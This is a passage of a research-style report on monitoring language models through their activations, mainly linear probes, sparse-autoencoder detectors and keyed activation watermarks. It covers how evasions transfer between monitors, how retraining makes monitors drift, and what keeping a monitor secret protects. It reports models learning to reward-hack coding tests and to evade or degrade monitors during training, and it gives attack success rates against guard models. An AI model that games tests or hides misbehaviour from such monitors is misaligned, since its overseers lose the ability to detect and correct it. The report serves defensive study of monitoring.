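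A sparse autoencoder's encoder can't add information that isn't in the activation. If an attacker made a harmful request produce exactly the same activations as a harmless one, every detector reading those activations would give the two requests the same score. If the activations differ, evasion of one detector may or may not transfer to another. For example, suppose an activation has two numbers. A linear probe adds them, while a sparse-autoencoder detector subtracts 1 from each, replaces negative results with zero, and then adds them. The linear probe's threshold is 3 and the sparse-autoencoder detector's is 1.

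| Activation | Linear probe | Sparse-autoencoder detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original: (3, 2) | 5, flagged | 3, flagged |
| Both numbers fall: (1, 1) | 2, missed | 0, missed |
| Second number falls a long way: (3, −2) | 1, missed | 2, flagged |

In the last row, the very low second number cancels the first in the linear probe, but in the detector it can only turn off its own feature, so the first feature still triggers the alarm.

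How a monitor is trained also affects how similar a surrogate is likely to be. Logistic regression has one best solution, but an autoencoder can learn different features in different training runs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a feature's relationship to a concept as specific to one trained version of the autoencoder, and recommends rechecking features after any retraining. A privately trained autoencoder might therefore be harder to copy than a retrained probe, though this too is an inference. This wouldn't apply if the defender used a public autoencoder, because an attacker could download the same one.

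### Sparse-autoencoder detectors on ordinary data

A second monitor isn't worth much if it detects little. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse-autoencoder detectors with ordinary probes on 113 classification datasets, mainly using Google's open model Gemma-2-9B. It tested whether adding sparse-autoencoder detectors to a range of ordinary methods improved results when the method that did best on validation data was chosen for each dataset. A sparse-autoencoder detector was chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test result became slightly worse. The conclusion was the same when training data was scarce or class sizes were unequal.

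This seems to contradict Tillman and Mossing, whose detectors beat plain probes on GPT-4o when training data was plentiful. Part of the difference comes from the choice of baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues found that detectors using each feature's highest value across the text beat methods that read only the last token on 19.6% of 60 datasets. The share fell to 8.7% when the baselines included attention probes, which can also draw on the whole text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, notes that such studies differ in how they select features, which classifiers they train and which baselines they use.

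Both teams found that sparse-autoencoder detectors can generalise poorly across languages. Tillman and Mossing's detectors were trained on English and did relatively badly on other languages. Kantamneni and colleagues found one possible reason in a task to detect the phrase "living room". One feature's AUROC fell from 0.99 in English to 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

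Changing a request's context or format can have a similar effect. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) tested 27 autoencoders for eight language models and found that adding irrelevant context to a request or changing its format consistently changed features more than small edits to wording or punctuation did. They then trained linear safety classifiers on the features of two models. Without retraining, the classifiers repeatedly misclassified some requests they had originally classified correctly once the context or format changed. Up to 20 features accounted for 43% of the total size of the feature contributions to the resulting score changes in one model and 56% in the other.

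Nobody made these changes to evade a monitor. But attacks often add context or unusual formatting, so a sparse-autoencoder detector could miss an attack that evades a linear probe simply because of its format. To distinguish this from transfer, a tester would need to put the same request in a similar wrapper that wasn't designed to evade the probe.

Some detectors learn only from harmless examples and flag whatever looks unusual. Chen and colleagues built two of these with sparse-autoencoder features and tested them on six models. The detectors' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.94, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for a linear probe trained on labelled harmful and harmless examples. The probe had much more information to learn from, so this isn't a fair comparison of features and raw activations. An anomaly detector might still complement a probe, because it could catch an attack that stays on the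 harmless side of the probe's boundary but is far from any normal text. Chen and colleagues didn't test their detectors on attacks that evade a probe.

### The closest measurement of carry-over

No known defensive study measures how often evasions of a linear probe also evade a sparse-autoencoder detector. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes that current sparse autoencoders aren't robust enough for reliable monitoring, but it considers attacks aimed at the autoencoder itself. A detector that is easy to evade directly can still catch attacks prepared against a different monitor.

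The closest defensive measurement involves classifiers that read text. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) compared two classifiers' scores on 49 attack inputs that had evaded the first classifier and hadn't targeted the second. Disagreement between the scores flagged 37 inputs (76%) when the second classifier was Llama Guard, and 94% with the best alternative.

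With only 49 inputs, sampling error alone could plausibly put the true rate for Llama Guard anywhere from about 62% to 85%. The 94% is probably a little optimistic because it is the result for the classifier that happened to do best. A disagreement between scores is also easier to trigger than a fixed alarm threshold, so more than 24% of the inputs might evade a second monitor that used such a threshold. Two probes on one model may share more weaknesses than these classifiers do, because the probes read activations from the same computation, while the classifiers are separate networks.

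## When training changes the monitored model

Unlike a text attack, training changes both the model's replies and its activations, so a monitor can fail on ordinary inputs.

This is mainly a problem for developers, who retrain their models often. A developer may also use one monitor's score in training and hold out another to check whether the model's behaviour has really improved. The check only works if training doesn't impair the held-out monitor.

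### Three causes of failure

Ordinary drift happens when training for an unrelated purpose rearranges the model's activations, so that a probe's old weights no longer fit them. Changed behaviour means the model writes different text, which makes its misbehaviour harder for the monitor to detect. Changed internal encoding happens when training rewards low monitor scores, and the model still misbehaves but represents the misbehaviour in a way the monitor doesn't detect.

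A developer can partly separate these causes by running new text through the old model. Let $t$ be a reply from the old model and $t'$ the new model's reply to the same request. Let $\mathbf{h}$ and $\mathbf{h}'$ be the activations that the old and new models compute for a text. The score of a linear probe with weights $\mathbf{w}$ then changes by

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}'(t') - \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}(t) = \underbrace{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}(t') - \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}(t)}_{\text{different text}} + \underbrace{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}'(t') - \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}(t')}_{\text{different internals}}$$

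Suppose the monitor's average score on harmful replies falls from 4 to 1 during training. If the new replies score 3 when run through the old model, the change in text accounts for 1 point of the fall and the change in the model's internals accounts for the other 2.

Drift and changed encoding both appear in the last term. To tell them apart, the developer can train a control copy on the same task without any monitor. If the control copy's internals also lower the score by 2 units, drift is enough to explain the fall. The developer can also fit a new probe to the trained model. If the new probe works well, the information is still there and the old probe was measuring the wrong direction.

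### Ordinary drift

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models, updated the models in twelve ways, and ran the unchanged probes on the same test prompts. Storing the weights at lower precision reduced the probes' AUROC by at least 0.05 in no more than 3.3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Probes that detect personal information were the most fragile.

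Since the prompts stayed the same, these losses came from changes in the models' internals. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in the 42 cases Duan checked, so most of the information was still present.

A probe can also keep its AUROC and still become useless at its old threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the monitored model with a publicly released successor. In 11 of 18 cases, the false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. AUROC never moved by more than 0.0058. Their two most extreme cases went in opposite directions:

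| Update | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, from base model to chat model | 1.01% to 15.12% | 39.6% to 79.1% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B chat model, from v0.1 to v0.2 | About 1% to about 0.06% | 73.8% to 36.5% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

The first update would annoy users, who would soon complain to the developer. The second is more dangerous because the monitor flags fewer prompts and misses nearly two-thirds of the harmful ones, while its AUROC still looks excellent.

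A uniform shift in scores can change the false-positive rate while leaving the ranking unchanged. Suppose harmless scores follow a bell curve and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their average, which flags 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is 1.03 above the new average and flags 15%. In 57 of the 63 cases for which Shire and Kim had registered predictions, the average and spread of the harmless scores accounted for the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to about 1% in all nine cases from the first phase of their study.

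It isn't obvious why Duan saw large falls in AUROC and Shire and Kim saw almost none. One possible reason is that Duan's probes read only the last token of the prompt, while Shire and Kim's averaged over many tokens, which may cancel out some of the disturbance. Shire and Kim's probes were also trained on several times as many examples.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reinforcing whatever earns reward on a task, can cause drift too. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on a coding reward with no monitor involved. Their probe read which of several tasks the prompt had assigned to a particular name, so it wasn't a safety monitor. The original probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and refitted probes reached 0.792, recovering about half of the loss. The model may have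 stored the rest of the information less clearly, or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

The speed of drift varies widely. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. But *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) notes that tools trained on a base model often still work on its chat version, with exceptions. A developer therefore can't assume either that a probe still works after further training or that it has failed.

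### Changed internal encoding

Drift can raise or lower a score, and training that rewards low scores lowers it. For example, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes as a training signal to try to make models safer. When the probe stayed fixed, the models' activations moved to the harmless side of its boundary, so anyone watching only that probe would have thought the training had worked. But the models kept complying with harmful requests, and their average harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1.

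Harmful behaviour fell when the researchers kept updating the probe during training. New linear probes for the resulting models had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to the figures for the original models, so the training hadn't removed this information. However, the researchers trained and tested these new probes on a fixed collection of labelled texts. The result is therefore better evidence that the models still recognise harmful text than that a probe would catch their own harmful replies.

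*Neural Chameleons*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, found that a model that learns to evade monitors through fine-tuning can also evade monitors that were not used in that training.

A held-out probe may also weaken when training uses no probe at all. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained a small model, Gemma-3-1B, to prefer less toxic replies. When they used a text classifier to judge toxicity, the share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 11%, and two held-out probes had an AUROC of 0.866 after training. When they used a probe instead, the held-out probes' AUROC was 0.938, and when they used ten together, it was 0.994.

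Most people would expect the reverse, since a held-out probe has more in common with other probes than with a text classifier. But Wehner and Fritz ran each condition only once and describe the results as noisy. New probes fitted after the text-classifier training scored 0.770, even worse than the held-out ones. The model may have lost some of the information, or the new probes may simply have had too few clear toxic examples to learn from. If only 11% of replies are toxic, a training set of 500 contains about 55 toxic examples, and those may be the subtle ones. The probes also read the trained model's activations on its own replies, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of changes in the text from those of changes inside the model.

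### The Aether experiment

Aether Research, an AI safety group, tested held-out monitors in a way that isolates changes in the model's behaviour. It trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on programming problems where passing a visible test earned the reward, so the model could write the expected answer directly into the code instead of solving the problem. In runs where the model did not cheat, its score levelled off at about 60%, so cheating could raise it substantially.

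In most runs, the suspicion of one monitor counted against the model, and the others only observed. Control runs had no monitor penalty. There were two language-model monitors, each in two configurations, and two probes:

| Monitor | What it judged | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Weak language model (Haiku 3) | The final output, or the reasoning and the output | AUROC of about 0.9 |
| Strong language model (DeepSeek-chat) | The final output, or the reasoning and the output | AUROC of about 0.99 |
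| Deception probe | Activations of the original Qwen3-8B | Trained on examples from outside the coding task |
| Cheating probe | Activations of the original Qwen3-8B | Trained on human-written honest and cheating solutions to these problems |

Both probes used activations from a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text, rather than activations from the model being trained. If a probe got worse, the text must have changed, because the frozen copy could not drift or develop a new internal encoding. The experiment therefore measures only the "different text" part of the equation and can't show whether the model learned to hide anything in its activations.

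A deployed probe normally reads the running model's own activations, so it would also be subject to drift and any changed encoding. But it could do better than the probes in this experiment if the trained model's activations contained signs of cheating that weren't in the text. The results therefore don't set an upper or lower limit on how well deployed probes would perform.

#### Two measures

The mean suspicion score is the average score that a monitor gives to cheating replies, on a scale from 0 to 1. A fall in this average suggests evasion, because more cheating will score below a threshold set before training. Degradation needs a measure that also takes account of honest replies. Aether used d-prime, the gap between the average scores for cheating and honest replies, measured in standard deviations. A common way to calculate it is

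$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{cheat}} - \mu_{\text{honest}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_{\text{cheat}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{honest}}^2\right)}}$$

where each $\mu$ is an average score and each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores around it. It is the quantity called $s$ in the earlier formula for AUROC, so a d-prime of 0 means guessing if both sets of scores follow bell curves.

For example, suppose cheating replies score 0.8 on average and honest replies score 0.4, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then d-prime is 4, and a threshold of 0.7 catches about 84% of the cheating. If training lowers both averages by 0.2, d-prime is still 4, but the same threshold catches only about 16%.

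#### What happened to the monitors

The model rarely evaded the strong monitors. When it did lower their suspicion scores for a cheating reply, the scores often fell only from 1.0 to 0.9. It mostly explored cheating against these monitors when the penalty was very low. The weak monitor was much easier to evade. Evasion of one of its configurations transferred well to the other, as we might expect, because both used the same language model and read overlapping text.

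Transfer between different kinds of monitor was weaker. Penalties from language-model monitors slightly lowered the probes' suspicion scores for cheating. Transfer in the other direction sometimes occurred, but apparently less often, and the uncertainty was large.

Aether also found that on the few occasions when the strong monitors' suspicion scores fell, the weak monitors' scores fell by at least about as much. This makes sense if cheating that can evade a strong monitor can usually evade a weak one too. However, the strong monitors' scores fell very little, so this result is poor evidence about what would happen if a model thoroughly fooled them.

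Most monitors' d-prime fell slightly even in the control runs, probably because the model's replies changed as it learned to cheat. After Aether subtracted this effect, it found that penalties from a probe degraded all the language-model monitors quite strongly, perhaps more than they degraded the other probe. Penalties from the weak monitors seemed to degrade the probes, while penalties from a strong monitor seemed to make most of the other monitors better at telling cheating from honest work. In some cases a held-out monitor degraded more than the monitor that supplied the penalty, and Aether couldn't explain why.

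Falls in suspicion were more closely linked across monitors than falls in d-prime. This suggests that training is more likely to make the model evade a held-out monitor than to degrade the monitor, although Aether was unsure how seriously to take the difference. If the difference is real, a held-out monitor that misses cheating at its old threshold may often work again at a new one.

#### One run in detail

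In one run, a penalty from the weak monitor that read both reasoning and output damaged every other monitor. The d-prime of the strong monitor in the same configuration fell from 3.75 to 1.25, and its AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.810. The weak monitors and the probes stopped separating cheating from honest work altogether, but for different reasons:

| Monitors | Cheating replies | Honest replies | Result |
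|---|---|---|---|
| Weak language model | Suspicion fell to about 0 | Also looked innocent | Evaded and degraded |
| Strong language model | Still looked suspicious | Looked more suspicious than before | Degraded but not evaded |
| Probes | Looked suspicious | Looked just as suspicious | Degraded but not evaded |

The model had started to write suspiciously even when its code was honest, so the strong monitor's scores for honest work rose towards its scores for cheating. The monitor had not become more lenient.

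A monitor with an AUROC of 0.810 would make a poor alarm. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width and the developer resets the threshold to flag 1% of honest replies, a d-prime of 3.75 gives a recall of about 92%, while a d-prime of 1.25 gives about 14%. Recalibration would stop the false alarms in this run, but the monitor would then miss most of the cheating.

#### How far the results go

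Aether trained one model in one environment a few dozen times, so each pairing of monitors has only a few runs. Its main averages also include only runs in which the model cheated on more than 10% of problems at some point. They therefore describe what happens to monitors once a model has learned to cheat, but don't measure how often training teaches a model to cheat.

The experiment shows that a monitor can weaken even when training never uses its score and uses a very different monitor instead. The individual patterns are much less certain, so it would be unwise to choose a monitor for training because strong monitors seemed to improve the others here.

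### Relying on a held-out monitor

Keeping a monitor's score out of training doesn't prevent drift, and a model trained against another monitor can still learn to misbehave in ways that neither monitor detects.

Suppose a developer trains a model against one monitor and the suspicion score of a held-out probe falls by half. The model may be behaving better, or the probe may be missing more bad behavior. The developer can't tell which from the score alone, so they need some replies they can check without the probe. Aether could do this by inspecting code for hard-coded answers. Honesty in an open-ended conversation is much harder to check, and this is where a developer would most want to rely on the probe.

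A developer can detect drift by running the new model on an old set of labelled conversations, since the text is the same and only the model's internals differ. But this won't show whether the model has learned a new style of misbehaviour. For that, the developer needs fresh replies from the trained model, including some confirmed bad ones. If training has made bad replies rare, finding enough of them may take many samples.

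In Aether's runs, monitors tended to degrade gradually, so a developer who checks the held-out monitor a few times during training is more likely to notice the decline than one who waits until the end. But each decision based on that monitor makes it less independent of training. If a developer trains twenty versions of a model and keeps the one with the lowest held-out suspicion score, they may have picked the best-behaved version or the one whose bad behaviour the monitor is worst at detecting. Stopping a run because the monitor can no longer separate known good replies from known bad ones is safer, since that decision doesn't favour models with low suspicion scores.

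## What keeping a monitor secret protects

Holding a monitor out of training stops the training process from rewarding low scores on it. A provider can also hide a monitor from users to make it harder to evade. How much this helps depends on what the provider hides.

| Secret | How an outsider could manage without it | What the provider can do if it gets out |
|---|---|---|
| That the monitor exists | Assume that any large service has one | Nothing |
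| How it works | Read published research and guess | Adopt a different design, which takes development and testing |
| Its trained parameters | Train a similar monitor on similar data | Retrain, though the new parameters may be close to the old ones |
| A random key | Infer it from the monitor's responses, if they reveal enough | Draw a new key |

### Kerckhoffs's principle and secret designs

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Petitcolas's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* gives the modern version, that a cipher's security must depend only on the choice of key and everything else counts as public knowledge. Under this principle, designers should assume that their opponents already have the design, but they don't have to publish it.

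Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity* gives two reasons why keys make better secrets than designs do. Defenders can easily use different keys in different places, so one leaked key does limited damage, but they can't easily vary the design. And if the key is random, they can calculate how much guessing an attacker would need, whereas nobody can predict how hard a design is to guess.

Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning with two tests for a legitimate secret. The defender must be able to replace it efficiently, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract any information about it. A fixed random vector added to a classifier's output would fail the second test, because anyone who knows what the output would be without the vector can subtract that from what they see and recover the vector.

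Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, because attackers first have to work out how it operates. They object that defenders come to rely on the secrecy, and that outsiders can't find flaws in a design they can't see. But they also describe one way AI differs from ordinary security. When people know which measure decides an outcome, they game it, so publishing the measure can make it less useful. A monitor's score is this kind of measure, and a user who knows how the monitor pools its token scores knows something about which texts it handles badly.

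Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, proposes deciding case by case whether to keep a defence secret. Secrecy works best when attackers get one attempt, learn little from it and can't tell anyone else. His main example is a pit covered with leaves, which may catch the first trespasser but won't catch anyone who has heard about it. People who attack language models can usually try many times and share what works, so by Swire's reasoning, hiding the design of a monitor that visibly blocks users is an unreliable defence. Cunningham and colleagues published the design of Anthropic's probe, though not its weights.

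### Why a random direction differs from a trained one

Hiding the weights of an ordinary probe protects little if outsiders can train a similar one. In the test by Aremu and colleagues, using a retrained probe raised evasion to 93%, so having the real weights could have added at most seven percentage points. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on classifiers, describes the same weakness in defences that hide a classifier's gradients. Attackers can easily get around these defences by training a surrogate classifier.

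The weights are a poor secret because they come from the data, and others can collect similar data. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, therefore require the secret part of an image classifier to be independent of the data. In their experiments, a secret key determined how the system shuffled an image's pixels before classifying it. *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Key-based Network* (2018) follows the same reasoning. Its algorithm is public, and the defender picks a key at random from an enormous number of possible keys.

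An activation monitor's key can be a random direction, which will almost certainly be nearly perpendicular to any key an attacker draws.

But a random direction is also unrelated to harm. Suppose activations vary equally in 4,000 directions and the harmful and harmless averages are three standard deviations apart. The typical gap between the averages along a random direction would be about 0.04 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of about 0.51. The provider has to change the model for a random direction to detect anything.

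### How activation watermarking works

Aremu and colleagues propose activation watermarking, which fine-tunes a model to produce a hidden signal, or watermark, in its activations when it writes something harmful. Someone with the right key can detect the signal.

The provider first draws a secret key $k$ and uses it to seed a random number generator. For each layer $\ell$ that the monitor will read, the generator produces a vector $\mathbf{w}_\ell$ of the same length as an activation. Each entry is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

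The monitor measures how closely the activation $\mathbf{h}_t^\ell$ for token $t$ points in the key's direction. It uses the cosine similarity, and adds up the results if it reads several layers:

$$c_t = \sum_{\ell} \frac{\mathbf{h}_t^\ell\cdot\mathbf{w}_\ell}{\|\mathbf{h}_t^\ell\|\,\|\mathbf{w}_\ell\|}$$

If an activation were (3, 4) and the key were (1, 0), the similarity would be 3/5, or 0.6.

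Next, the provider fine-tunes the model on labelled harmful and harmless replies. Let $s$ be 1 for a harmful reply and −1 for a harmless one. The training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t\in J}\left[\mathrm{KL}_t - s\,\lambda\,r_t\,c_t\right]$$

The term $\mathrm{KL}_t$ measures how far the model's next-token predictions have moved from those of a frozen copy of the original, so it discourages fine-tuning from changing what the model writes. The other term trains harmful activations to point towards the key and harmless ones to point away from it. A larger $\lambda$ gives a stronger watermark.

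$J$ is the part of the reply that counts. In a harmful reply, it begins at the first token that a separate guard model marks as unsafe, so the training doesn't attach the watermark to a harmless opening. The weight $r_t$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 across $J$, because harmful replies tend to become more explicit as they go on. In further tests, this weighting gave a consistently higher AUROC than weighting all tokens equally.

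Once the model is in use, nobody has marked where the harm begins, so the monitor averages over the whole reply. Later tokens again count for more. If a reply has $n$ tokens, numbered from 1, its score is

$$T_k = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n} (t/n)\,c_t}{\sum_{t=1}^{n} (t/n)}$$

For example, a four-token reply with similarities of −0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6 scores 0.39, compared with a plain average of 0.25.

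Finally, the provider sets the threshold on held-out harmless replies, as with any other monitor. Aremu and colleagues set it once per key, before running any attacks. Fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters took about four hours on a single graphics card, and the scoring adds almost nothing to the computation needed to run the model.

The key determines where the signal appears but not what triggers it, which depends on the labels. Aremu and colleagues describe the method as distilling a text-based monitor into the model's activations. If the labelled examples leave out some kind of harm, the model may never learn to produce the signal for it, whichever key the provider draws.

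### How well the key protects the monitor

Aremu and colleagues tested the watermark on Qwen2.5-7B with an automated attack. In one version, the attack ignored monitors. In the other, it used a surrogate's verdicts, and the surrogate for the watermark had a different key from the deployed monitor. The attacker never received any feedback from the deployed monitor. Every monitor had a 1% false-positive rate, and the figures are the share of harmful replies that it missed:

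| Deployed monitor | Attack that ignored monitors | Attack with a surrogate | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen3Guard | 88% | 79% | 88% |
| Ordinary probe | 75% | 93% | 93% |
| Activation watermark | 68% | 37% | 68% |

With a surrogate, the attack evaded the watermark 37% of the time, less than half as often as it evaded the next-best monitor. This comparison exaggerates the watermark's advantage because attackers don't have to use a surrogate. Aremu and colleagues assume an attacker with unlimited computing power, who could presumably work out that the attack does better against the watermark without one. If attackers choose the better option against each monitor, they evade the watermark 68% of the time and the others 88% to 93% of the time, which leaves the watermark with a much smaller advantage.

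It is also strange that the surrogate lowered the attack's success rate against the watermark. Aremu and colleagues explain the fall by saying that evasion of one random key doesn't transfer to another, but that alone should have left the rate near 68%. The rates against the guard models fell too, though by less, so the restrictions that a surrogate places on the attack may be part of the reason.

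Aremu and colleagues compared the watermark with the ordinary probe, which they trained on the same data and layers. This doesn't quite isolate the effect of the key, although they say it does, because watermarking also trains the model to separate harmful activations from harmless ones. A model fine-tuned towards a publicly known direction would be a cleaner comparison.

#### Transfer between keys

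The 37% is an average over pairs of keys. For each key, the researchers collected prompts that produced harmful replies and evaded that key's monitor, then tried them on monitors with other keys. Across pairs, the evasion rate ranged from 24% to 59%, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. If each comparison used 200 harmful prompts, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 3 points, so some pairs of monitors probably share more weaknesses than others. A provider who draws a single key can't know in advance how well its monitor will catch prompts that evade another key's monitor.

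Aremu and colleagues believe that the remaining transfer comes from replies that barely activate the watermark under any key. If so, changing the key wouldn't help with those replies, and the provider would need to improve the labels or the fine-tuning instead. The scores on attacks that ignored monitors fit this explanation. The watermark had an AUROC of 0.90 on the automated attack but still missed 68% of the harmful replies at its 1% setting, because many of them scored about as high as the highest-scoring harmless ones.

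A stronger test required each candidate prompt to produce a harmful reply and evade four monitors with different keys. Only 16 of 1,000 candidates passed. Six of those 16 (37.5%) also evaded a monitor with a fifth key. That rate is almost the same as with a single surrogate, so using four keys seems not to have helped the attacker. But with only 16 candidates, the 95% confidence interval runs from 18% to 61%, so using four keys could have helped or hurt the attacker considerably.

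The result is also weak evidence against the idea that some replies barely activate any key. If it were right, candidates that evade four monitors should mostly be such replies, and most should have evaded the fifth too. The sample is too small to settle the question.

Aremu and colleagues also report an overall success rate of 0.6% (six of 1,000 attempts). This figure overstates the defence's strength, because the attacker can discard 984 of the failures on their own computer. The provider then sees at most 16 attempts, six of which succeed.

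#### Transfer between models

In another test, the surrogate was a watermarked version of a different model, Mistral-7B, with its own key. The researchers sent the resulting prompts unchanged to the watermarked Qwen model, and also to the original Qwen model without a monitor:

| Type of attack | Harmful replies from the original model | Harmful and undetected with the watermark | Second figure as a share of the first |
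|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised wording | 19.3% | 4.6% | 24% |
| Fictional framing | 11.6% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Translation | 24.2% | 13.2% | 55% |
| Automated search | 31.7% | 0.5% | 2% |

The last column would be the monitor's miss rate if the original and fine-tuned models gave harmful replies equally often. But fine-tuning could have made the model refuse more or fewer requests, so part of the reduction might not be due to detection. Translated requests are the clear weak point, and they are also the simplest of the four for an ordinary user to try.

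#### What the watermark costs

Unlike an ordinary probe, a watermark changes the model. Aremu and colleagues ran seven benchmarks on models fine-tuned with ten random seeds. Scores on a broad set of reasoning tasks didn't fall, and scores for general knowledge and truthfulness fell by less than one percentage point. Instruction following fell by 1.4 points, two maths tests by 1.7 and 1.3, and coding by 2.2. Some of these differences are no larger than the variation between seeds. On a 14-billion-parameter version, instruction following didn't measurably change.

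Two points on a coding test matter to AI companies, which compete over margins of that size. A provider would also have to repeat its safety tests on the fine-tuned model, and redo both the fine-tuning and the tests for every update.

In return, it could give each policy its own direction and learn which policy a reply had broken. Aremu and colleagues tested this by teaching a model the secrets of 20 fictional people, with a separate watermark for each person. When the model disclosed a secret, the strongest watermark identified the right person 80% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Accuracy would probably be lower for real policies, such as those on fraud and hacking, because they overlap far more than facts about invented people do.

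### What leaks and enforcement give away

Activation watermarking only partly passes Carlini and colleagues' tests for a legitimate secret. The provider can draw a new key instantly, but has to fine-tune the model again before it works, because the old key is built into the model. The keyed defence for image classifiers in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) has the same drawback, since replacing its key means retraining the classifier. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model takes only four hours on one graphics card, but fine-tuning and retesting a much larger one would take far more computing time.

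Keeping the key secret also depends on keeping the fine-tuned weights secret. Fine-tuning makes the secret direction one of the clearest differences between harmful and harmless activations, so someone who stole the weights could probably find it by training an ordinary probe. Taran and colleagues make a similar assumption about their image defence, which works only if attackers can't see the numbers inside the system. A watermark therefore suits a company that hosts a modified open model without releasing its weights.

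A detector that relies on a random secret can fail if an attacker learns the secret. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested a system that examines a model's responses for signs that someone is stealing the model's weights. When the attacker didn't know the system's random seed, every simulated attack raised an alarm, typically within 15 responses. When the attacker knew the seed, results varied by model, and on two models at most 1.7% of attacks had raised an alarm after 250 responses. This system wasn't an activation monitor, but a leaked watermark key could do similar damage to one, because the attacker could build a surrogate that reads the same direction as the real monitor.

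#### Blocks and bans

Even if the key never leaks, an attacker who can see what the provider blocks has feedback and is no longer a no-box attacker. Of the 16 candidates that evaded four keys, six also evaded the fifth, so this attacker would need between two and three attempts on average to find one that works.

An account ban gives slower and vaguer feedback, because it may come long after the conversation that caused it, with many others in between. An attacker with several accounts can still compare those that are banned with those that aren't. On its *Threat Intelligence* page, Anthropic describes investigating suspicious activity and then banning the accounts involved. It also publishes reports on the methods that malicious users have tried, which help other defenders but also give attackers some idea of what Anthropic can detect.

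An employee who describes the monitor's design reveals only what the provider should treat as public under Kerckhoffs's principle. But if an employee reveals which conversations the monitor flagged, the attacker gets the same feedback as from a visible block, and the provider may not find out.

Attackers can respond to feedback quickly. Anthropic (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that used AI to rebuild and redeploy its hacking tools automatically whenever security products detected them. Detection used to force such groups to write new tools by hand. Automation reduces this work, so a defender benefits less from visibly blocking each attempt.

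#### Silent logging

Swire contrasts the hidden pit with a hidden camera. A trespasser who sees a companion fall into the pit knows where it is, but a trespasser caught on camera learns nothing unless the owner publishes the pictures. On this reasoning, secrecy protects surveillance much better than it protects a barrier, even against repeated attacks. It would likewise protect a monitor that only logs its alarms better than one that blocks replies, because attackers can see when a reply is blocked.

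Acting on what a secret monitor detects can reveal that the monitor exists. British intelligence faced a similar problem in the First World War, when it decrypted a German telegram that offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. Publishing the telegram would help bring the Americans into the war, but would also warn the Germans that their code was broken. According to Swire, the British solved the problem by making the leak appear to come from within the Mexican government. A provider faces a milder version of this problem whenever it bans someone because a secret monitor flagged them. It can wait, ban many accounts together, or act only when it has other evidence that would explain the decision, but each of these gives the user more time to do harm.

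Logging also doesn't take back a harmful reply. If a user wants to send spam, the provider can close the account before they have sent much, but if they want instructions for a weapon, one reply may be enough, and the log will only help investigators afterwards. Aremu and colleagues count the attacker as defeated at the first flagged reply. This is reasonable if the provider can act before the attacker benefits, but it overstates the monitor's protection if the reply itself gives the attacker what they need.

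### Audit, notice and appeal

Silent monitoring also keeps mistakes hidden from users, and even a low false-positive rate produces many of them on a large service. Users can't complain about a secret flag on their account as they could about a blocked reply, and they may never learn why they later lost access. Aremu and colleagues acknowledge that covert monitoring risks becoming opaque surveillance, and that providers could use it to enforce rules that users would contest.

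Hall and colleagues argue that people need some way to trust systems they can't understand or avoid, such as outside testing or regulation. They note that the European Union's AI Act includes parts of a "right to know" about decisions that affect people. Swire argues that government agencies and companies with monopoly power tend to keep more secrets than is good for society, since neither faces much pressure from competitors. By his reasoning, a provider's claim that security requires secrecy deserves some suspicion, even when it is partly true.

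#### Outside audit

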